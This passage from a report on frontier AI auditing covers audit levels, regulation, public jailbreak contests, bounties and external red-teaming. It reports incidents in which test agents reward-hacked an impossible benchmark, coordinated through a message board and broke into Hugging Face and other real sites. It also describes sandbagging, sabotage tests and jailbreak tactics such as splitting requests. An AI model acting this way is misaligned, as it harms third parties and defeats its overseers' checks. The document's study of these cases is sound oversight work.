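| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities | All models and training data, all relevant staff, continuing access to internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
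| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its computing hardware | All of the above, tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Very little, mainly that nobody has an entirely new way to cheat | Continuous | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Suppose the developer of the chat assistant wants an audit of its claim that the assistant won't help with a dangerous biological task. After three weeks at AAL-1, an auditor could report that standard tests had found no such help. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that it had followed its release procedure. An AAL-2 auditor should catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss deliberate fraud, such as the company keeping a second version of the assistant off its list of models.

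To rule that out, an AAL-3 auditor would account for the company's computing power, since a large undeclared training run would leave some of it unexplained. At AAL-4, the auditor would no longer trust the company's hardware records. The paper compares this level to verifying arms-control treaties and suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

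The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 around $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

That goal no longer looks far off, because METR's team at Anthropic has the contact with staff and much of the internal access that AAL-2 requires. AAL-3 is a much bigger step. Its auditors may examine any system, process or decision, but Anthropic does not give METR access to model architecture or legally privileged information.

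### Red-teaming within an audit

Red-teaming is part of almost every level. At AAL-1, auditors make a limited number of attacks to find where a system's safeguards fail. At AAL-2, they attack more extensively and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. They also compare statistical signatures to check that the model they attacked is the same one that customers use. At AAL-4, the red team tests the audit itself by trying to fool the tools meant to detect cheating.

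The audit includes more than red-teaming because a red team can be right about the system it tested and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. The paper calls this an abstraction error and describes several ways it can happen. The red team might find the public assistant secure when the company has also supplied a big customer with a version that has weaker filters. Engineers might relax a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single chat might still help if an agent splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. Thieves could also copy the model's weights and run it without filters, and the paper notes that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

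A better red team would find the agent's trick, but it would find the customer's version only if somebody first listed the company's models, which is an auditor's job. A red team can use an auditor's interviews and records to decide where to attack. Red teams can also help auditors, because a company's documents can describe a monitoring system that a tester could easily defeat, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic.

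### How European banks do it

European financial supervisors already run compulsory red-team exercises. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a common framework for attacking banks in the way real criminals or hostile states would. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests a legal duty for the financial firms that the authorities select. These firms must normally undergo one at least every three years, on the live systems that support their critical functions. A test goes through these stages:

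1. **Preparation.** A small control team inside the bank, sworn to secrecy, decides which critical functions to test, and the authority approves the scope.
2. **Threat intelligence.** A specialist provider studies who would want to attack this particular bank and by what methods, then writes scenarios for the testers.
3. **Attack.** The red team carries out the scenarios for at least twelve weeks. The bank's defenders don't know that it is a test.
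4. **Closure.** Attackers and defenders write their reports and replay the attack together. The bank draws up a plan for repairs, and the authority attests that the test met the requirements.

Under DORA, a firm may use its own testers if the authority approves them and is satisfied that they have enough resources and no conflict of interest. Such a firm must hire external testers for every third test, and its threat-intelligence provider must always be external. The most important banks, broadly those that the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only external testers.

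The separate threat-intelligence provider is the part of the banking rules most worth copying. In OpenAI's external campaigns, the company's staff usually set the first priorities, so testers may never look for a danger the staff didn't think of. Under the banking rules, the provider considers who would attack and how before testing begins. DORA also doesn't require deciding whether insiders or outsiders are better in general, since it uses insiders for their knowledge of the systems and brings in outsiders at fixed intervals to check the insiders' work.

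Bank security testing has limits as a model for testing AI. Banks know what thieves want and can learn from decades of real attacks, while nobody has comparable experience of an AI agent that sets out to deceive its developer. The bank still hires the testers, and the findings go to the bank and its supervisor instead of the public. The authority attests only to how the test was run, not to whether the bank is secure.

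### What the European Union requires of AI developers

The EU's AI Act directly requires red-teaming of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing. The act does not specify whether employees or outsiders must do the work.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test a model. They don't need outsiders if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They are also excused if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none, but they must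 then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves scarce evaluators from repeating old work, but its value depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "similarly safe". The second is harder to police because a developer that offers poor terms may attract no good evaluators and can then go ahead without one.

The European Commission can also test a model itself. The AI Act allows it to get access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In March 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation that describes this access in more detail. Under the draft, inspectors could examine model weights, everything the developer's employees can use, and the infrastructure on which the model runs. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations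 and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the draft on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict oversight of AI.

They could also order the developer to switch off any logging that would let it watch the evaluation. This would give them an advantage over the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, who work on computers the companies supply, because a developer that can watch a test can prepare its model for the next one. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for the same protection for auditors and mentions a technical way to provide it. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

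The draft would let the Commission keep a dangerous model off the market while it investigates. But Uuk found that it set no minimum length for an evaluation, didn't require the outcome to be published, and didn't clearly entitle inspectors to a version of the model without safeguards. The last gap could be the most damaging, because inspectors can't tell what a model can do from its refusals alone.

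### Illinois: an audit of compliance

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, the act mostly follows the California and New York laws on advanced AI but is the only one of the three to require an independent audit.

The duty applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, they must publish a framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human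 supervision, or escapes control. The framework must also cover models that only the company's staff use.

An outside auditor must check every year whether the company has complied with the rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the company publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the work, though the company can require the auditor to read it on the premises without taking notes. The report must describe any material departure from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and name everyone who worked on the audit. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

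Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work as intended. This is better than relying on a company's word, because an auditor with access to the records should notice if a developer promises to test every model for biological risks and skips one.

But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own framework, and the developer writes that framework, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. A company could therefore set a lenient threshold, keep to it and pass. On outside testing, the developer only has to describe its approach. The act does not oblige the auditor to attack a model or to judge whether the company's own red team tried hard enough. An Illinois audit would cover much of the organisational work of AAL-2 but could leave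 out nearly all the technical work.

The act also puts little pressure on companies that resist. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. The $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company covered, and about what an AAL-2 audit might cost. Embarrassment would probably deter a company more than the fine. The company also makes the redactions, which it must describe and justify, but the act does not expressly give the auditor the right to dispute them in public, as METR can at Anthropic. Even the Attorney General's copy of the report may be redacted.

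Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's own if the state's emergency management agency designates the federal rule as equivalent. The agency can do so only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The White House accord that OpenAI signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't create such a duty.

### California: auditors before audits

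California started with the auditors. SB 813, one of two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are free from the control of the companies they assess. Verifiers may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the outcome. The agency must also work out how to suspend or remove a verifier for failings such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor security.

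The law states explicitly that no developer has to hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and a higher set for systems that go well beyond them. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two sets of standards.

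The law may still give developers a reason to seek an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit under one of the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers that expect lawsuits might therefore pay for an audit, including some that mainly want a certificate to show a jury, so the agency has good reason to be strict about whom it designates.

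AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits the law covers. The public will be able to report misconduct. An auditor may not seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit. That rule would have prohibited the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic if it had applied to METR's assessment.

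Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028. California has until that month to prepare its criteria, and its register opens a year later. The first Illinois audits will therefore probably take place before any state has officially recognised an auditor.

### Will audits turn into checklists?

Opponents of early regulation think this order is backwards. At a hearing on AB 1405, summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She argued that AI auditing has no objective standards, so a register would give official status to audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that would rather not pay for audits, but researchers with no such interest describe the same gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most standards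 for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and were meant for systems with one narrow task. It also finds no stable scientific consensus to put in their place.

Without an agreed test for safety, an auditor will tend to check what is easy to verify, such as whether the company has a policy on biological risks and whether the right executive signed it. It is harder to determine whether the red team would have found a rare jailbreak. Over the years, a company can learn to produce all the right documents, and the audit then measures how well it prepares them.

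Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements. The comparison helps his case less than he suggests, because financial auditors apply accounting rules that took generations to settle. But it does show that auditors can work to a standard that is still changing. Waiting would also delay learning which audit methods work, because people have to use them to find out.

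*Frontier AI Auditing* treats auditing by checklist as a serious danger and proposes several defences. The process would be standard, but auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the scope when they found something odd. Every conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they changed, for instance when the developer replaced a filter. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

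These measures would help, but the banking rules contain a simpler one. DORA requires testers to actually attack the bank, using current intelligence about who might attack it. A bank can't pass by producing a policy, and the supervisor can see whether the testers got in without an agreed definition of a secure bank. Illinois could do the same by requiring each annual audit to include a red-team exercise whose scenarios the developer did not write. The law would specify who chooses the scenarios, how long the attack lasts and who receives the results, and leave the techniques to the testers.

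### Are there enough auditors?

A good audit needs people who understand AI models, computer security, dangerous biology and the way companies make decisions, and few organisations have all of this expertise. Uuk describes the pool of qualified candidates as very limited. Until August 2028, he would therefore let the Commission appoint evaluators regardless of their past ties to AI developers, even if they have just left one, provided that they have no current ties and declare their interests. Stricter rules would apply after that. In both periods, evaluators would have to wait 12 months before taking a job with a developer. The EU's medicines agency, by comparison, bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

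This is a reasonable trade-off for a short time. A former employee knows where a company keeps its embarrassing records and is hard to mislead about them. The job an evaluator hopes to get next probably threatens her independence more than the one she has left, and the waiting period addresses that risk.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would make the limited supply of evaluators go further by having a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors, so that no single organisation needed every skill. It also proposes automating part of the work, if that proves possible. Transluce's experience suggests that good evaluators can at least be found for a narrow task. The larger hope is that a legal duty will create steady demand and so persuade people to enter the profession. The risk is that general auditing firms, which know how to run a compliance audit and can recruit quickly, will take the work before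 the specialists have grown enough to compete.

The shortage of competent auditors is a stronger objection to some laws than to others. SB 315 applies only to rich companies with very large models, so it should require only a handful of audits a year. If every business with a chatbot had to hire an auditor, there would almost immediately be too few competent ones. Even for the largest developers, the shortage is a reason to start with a few demanding tests, because an annual audit of everything would leave a team the size of METR's at Anthropic little time to try attacks.

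## Opening the test to the public

Good auditors are scarce, but almost anyone can try to make a chatbot misbehave. A public test can draw on thousands of people the developer did not choose.

These people also use the system in ways its builders may not think of. Austin Carson, founder of the AI nonprofit SeedAI, argued in a KQED report that people with different backgrounds use language and think critically in different ways. A language model's answer depends on the wording of the request, so a teenager using slang may get an answer that the model refused to give the company's own testers.

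A developer can leave a known critic out of a commissioned team, but it can't easily stop her from testing a product that everyone can use. If she has signed nothing, she can publish her findings the same day without sending the developer a draft, a freedom that experts under contract usually give up.

### DEF CON in 2023 and later contests

In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas hosted a public red-teaming event organised by SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and the conference's AI Village. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public event of its kind. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* lists eight suppliers of models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participants chose challenges from a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and earned points for completing them, such as 20 for getting a model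 to defame a celebrity and 50 for getting it to show bias against a particular group.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports 2,244 participants. In two and a half days they held 17,469 conversations and exchanged 164,208 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. The participants included 220 community college students and others from organisations that usually have no part in the early stages of a technology.

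That is about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation, which is enough to bring out a false claim or a prejudice, but a patient attacker would spend far longer. Public testers also rarely get a version without safeguards for comparison. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, told a workshop described by Stanford HAI that red-teaming works better the more closely it mimics real use. Most people who misuse a chatbot also have only the ordinary product, so shallow access is a fair way to test safeguards against them, though it is useless for finding out what a model did during training.

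The companies had no say in who tested the models, but they had closer ties to the report. Some of its authors worked for Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models, and the organisers sent it to their corporate, government and civil-society partners for review before publication. The authors stated that their analysis was independent.

CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by one of the winners, explains that the organisers of the next DEF CON challenge switched from seeking one-off jailbreaks to seeking flaws that the model card had failed to capture. A model card is the developer's description of what a model is supposed to do. The change makes the results more useful for assurance, because a flaw that contradicts the model card disproves something a customer might have relied on, while one offensive answer reveals little about a model in general.

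Contests have since shifted to agents. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak models from leading developers.

### Anthropic's invited and open rounds

Anthropic has tested the same kind of safeguard with both a selected group and an open one. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field.

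Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the invited round, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of both.

| | Invited round | Open round |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week in February 2025 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours (average estimate 4,720) | About 3,700 hours |
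| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight questions, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Result | No universal jailbreak; nobody got more than six answers as detailed as an unguarded model's | Four passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

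One report in the invited round at first looked like a complete success. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the answer, but a programming error in the surrounding system then let a short stretch of text through.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the open round, so Anthropic would have reported a clean result if it had ended the round then. All four successes came in the last two days, after Anthropic had announced prizes partway through the round. It judged a second jailbreak borderline universal and paid the four winners $55,000 in total, more than it had promised.

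The rounds differed in too many ways to conclude that the public beat the experts. An automated grader told the open round's participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have updated them and investigated suspicious users. The invited group faced a prototype that refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic had since made the system more permissive, and the open round appears to have used a later version, which the invited testers might also have been able to break.

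The comparison does show how poorly a clean test result carries over to a changed system. Anthropic had run 10,000 automated attacks on the updated classifiers, which stopped more than 95% of them, and considered the new version about as robust as the prototype. People then found a universal jailbreak in the new version within a week, with roughly as much effort as the invited group had spent on the prototype without finding one.

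The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the prize rule, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the rule because a beginner needs correct help with most steps of a dangerous process and can't check the answers. That reasoning is sound for beginners, but a trained chemist may be missing only one step, and six detailed answers out of ten could be enough for her.

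### The bounties of 2026

Anthropic limited its next bounty to invited participants so that it could respond to submissions promptly, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the current scheme, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, but have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, while Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

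OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set similar rules for biology. It asked vetted testers for one prompt that would get answers to five dangerous questions, and its non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. In July OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

By contrast, the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March is public, but it excludes jailbreaks. It pays for other kinds of failure, such as an attack in which a stranger plants text that takes over a user's agent. OpenAI's separate bounty for conventional security flaws now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

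Both companies therefore choose the people who may look for biological jailbreaks, which makes these programmes closer to commissioned testing than to a public test. Secrecy makes sense until they have repaired a flaw, but much less sense afterwards. They could at least let testers report that a universal jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took, while keeping the method secret.

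Open programmes also attract bad reports, and AI has made these much easier to write. The open-source project curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable submissions, many of them AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The software platform GitHub split its bounty programme into a public and a private scheme, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

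Developers can filter out much of this noise by demanding proof. OpenAI's security bounty offers a 15% bonus for a flaw that its engineers can reproduce, and its safety bounty accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold saves staff time but is too high for some attacks, because a criminal who can send the same planted text to thousands of people would be satisfied if it worked one time in ten.

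Microsoft has taken another route with its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Siva Kumar explains that the company gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents without conditions on what they study or deliver. It is also building a network of specialists who will take part in its own tests where its staff lack a language, a technical field or knowledge of a region. The gifts may produce research that Microsoft would not have commissioned, whereas the specialists will work on tests that it commissions. EXTRA brings in more kinds of people, as the advocates of public testing want, but Microsoft still chooses both the laboratories and the specialists.

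### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

People who test a product without an invitation may be breaking its terms of use, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Many speakers at the October 2024 workshop held by universities and Humane Intelligence wanted "safe harbours" for them. A safe harbour is a commitment, in law or in a company's rules, not to punish people who test in good faith.

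Security researchers already have some legal protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council wanted laws to explicitly protect research on other failures too, such as bias, toxicity and harmful outputs. Otherwise, a researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks passwords could have more legal protection than one who shows that it gives racist advice. Geiger also said that the campaign would benefit from real examples of research that legal fears had prevented, so advocates evidently still needed better evidence of the harm.

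Company promises have the same gap. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure policy on HackerOne had the standard safe harbour for security research, but its entry for an AI safe harbour was blank. The blank entry doesn't mean Anthropic would sue anyone, but it leaves a cautious tester without a promise that covers AI testing.

Testers also need to know whom to tell when they find a flaw. With ordinary software, the finder usually warns the maker privately and publishes once a repair is available. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that AI had no such routine and that he wrote a paper and put it online. A flaw in one model may also affect every company that has built a product on that model, and it isn't clear which of them a researcher should warn.

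Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a proposal called coordinated flaw disclosure. Developers would publish fuller model cards, so that anyone reporting a flaw could point to the claim in the card that it contradicted. Automated checks would verify reports, and an adjudication process would handle disputes. The range of flaws covered would change as people found new uses for AI.

A dispute in June 2026 showed why adjudication is needed. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of their report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

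Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Few people could check this. Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, said she was the only outside expert to have read the report, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Around the model's launch, Anthropic had also rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken it, SecurityWeek reported. There was no agreed definition for settling either dispute.

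Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, and depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- For how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

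If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak gets a 0 whatever the other answers are. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the same output would score 0.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which limits a developer's power to play down a finding. The developer could still give low marks on the four questions, so the scale needs an outside judge, like the one in Ghosh's proposal. The scale would then also help companies sort through noisy reports and help governments judge when a finding is worth acting on.

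### What the public gets to decide

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) is based on 26 interviews about red-teaming and observations of three public events. It reports that in most exercises, organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to a system and ask them to make it misbehave, then use the results to fix the system and to test later models. Nearly all the testing consists of writing prompts. Interviewees who had done red-teaming in other fields often complained that this approach neglects what those fields have learned, for example that accidents tend to arise from an organisation's normal routines.

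Singh and colleagues also found that public events let people judge only systems that companies have already built, and give them no direct way to shape a system during development. The researchers ask whether such events treat the public as something to protect or as a resource to use, and they want a broader debate about how much safety people can reasonably expect.

*DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the organisers of the DEF CON event shared its data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, but sharing data does not oblige anyone to act on it. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told IEEE Spectrum that good red-teaming can help fix vulnerabilities but does not address the gap in regulating AI in the public interest.

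Defenders can point out that the events also teach people how models fail, which Singh and colleagues count as a benefit. Public findings can also lead to repairs. Anthropic opened the classifiers to public testing before putting them into its products, and said it would use the results to improve them.

Even there, the participants had no say in whether a safeguard that fails within a week is good enough. A developer could give them more influence without handing over the decision, by announcing before the event which findings would delay a release and explaining afterwards what it did about each serious one. These commitments would make it much harder to ignore the findings and release the model unchanged.

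## Whether outsiders find what insiders miss, and what finding nothing proves

Outsiders may find failures that even a good internal red team misses, because people who know a system well make assumptions about it. Engineers who designed a filter tend to attack it where they expect it to be weak, while an outsider who doesn't share that expectation may attack it elsewhere. Internal staff do have the advantage of knowing the training data, the checkpoints and the earlier failures, whereas an outsider may spend the first week learning how the system works.

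An experiment could settle much of this by having two equally skilled teams, one internal and one external, attack the same version of a model for the same number of weeks and then comparing the flaws they find. The published cases are less controlled, because the outsiders usually had less access or less time than the staff, or were answering a different question.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

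In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called the exchange the first of its kind. Each team had the skills and software of an internal red team but had not built the models it was testing.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's public API, and OpenAI relaxed some of the filters that would have interfered with the tests. An automated auditor built on Anthropic's model, Claude, made up situations and played the user. Claude also graded the conversations, and staff reviewed some of the results by hand. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

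GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than the team expected. Under standing instructions that encouraged compliance, they helped simulated users with tasks such as planning terrorist attacks, and a plain request was usually enough. The reasoning model o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of the tests.

Anthropic's results don't fully support VentureBeat's summary of the two companies' findings, which was that reasoning models resist jailbreaks while general chat models are open to misuse. On misuse, o4-mini did worse than o3, although both are reasoning models. When the team ran a second automated auditor 50 times on each model, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models, so a single outside team using one method could have reported either ranking.

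OpenAI may already have known how permissive its models were, so these findings don't prove that its staff had missed anything. There is better evidence that OpenAI found things Anthropic had missed. Bowman and colleagues write that OpenAI's tests helped Anthropic learn about limitations in its own models. This may be partly politeness in a joint announcement, but companies don't often volunteer that a competitor has taught them about their product's weaknesses.

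The exchange also showed how unfamiliarity with a model can distort an outsider's tests. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, so in many of the tests OpenAI's models had to use tools in a format they weren't used to. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by saying they would use a tool and then ending their turn without using it. In a separate test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own software, which dropped the models' hidden reasoning between turns. A tester who missed this problem might have reported that OpenAI's models were bad at sabotage.

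Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and often need people who know the other company's models. They think publishing test materials would make it easier for more outsiders to take part.

### Six days at OpenAI

The three outside researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face had access to the models' unedited reasoning, which the cross-company testers lacked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they used this access.

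OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another through a shared software store and set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

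According to the investigators, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Simon Willison had written in July that the attack was an attempt to get the test's solutions, which was a natural reading of what was public then.

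Questions from the outside investigators also improved the evidence. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked how OpenAI had built the dataset, and they noted its gaps in their drafts. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not the transcripts showed signs of the intrusion. A search for break-ins can easily miss the conversations that led up to them. The larger set also helped the investigators correct one of their mistakes. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in the agents' plans, but it was part of the name of an agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others.

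METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, the last at OpenAI's request. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The AI agents that helped them read the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

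The investigators depended on insiders throughout. Nine OpenAI researchers explained the records to them, and the company based its own report partly on the investigators' work, so nobody can tell what each side would have found alone. METR and Redwood's three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring is a simpler case, because the outsiders discovered what METR calls "a number of novel vulnerabilities".

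### When the outside tester makes the mistake

Outsiders can also miss things that insiders find. Irregular ran hacking exercises for OpenAI and other developers and told the models that they were offline, but its configuration error had let OpenAI's models onto the internet. In one exercise, the fictional target's name matched a real web address. OpenAI reports that its model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation, and used login details it found there. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among those that compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

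After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents. They involved six runs, and the earliest dated from April, as Willison (2026) noted. For about three months, neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the exercises appears to have noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic says all four happened in exercises built by the same partner.

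The error also casts doubt on the test results. If a model attacks a real company instead of the test target and never finds the hidden flag, an automatic scorer could record a failure, and a reader would conclude that the model is bad at hacking.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the public disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. Critics objected that the firm still hadn't given the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

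AISI handled a similar mistake better by making it public, since an outside tester's mistakes do much less damage if other people can see them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them exactly how they could use it, and some went beyond the exercise. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The Record reports that AISI then named the models, disclosed the number and nature of the incidents, and promised an independent review.

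### Estimating what both teams missed

When an internal and an external team have tested the same system, the overlap between their lists of flaws gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose the developer's own team finds 40 flaws in the chat assistant and an external team, working separately, finds 30. When they compare lists, 12 flaws appear on both. The internal team therefore found 12 of the external team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the assistant, its own 40 flaws make up 40% of the total, and the total is

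40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the teams found only 12 flaws in common. After a standard correction for small numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of flaws runs from about 65 to 129.

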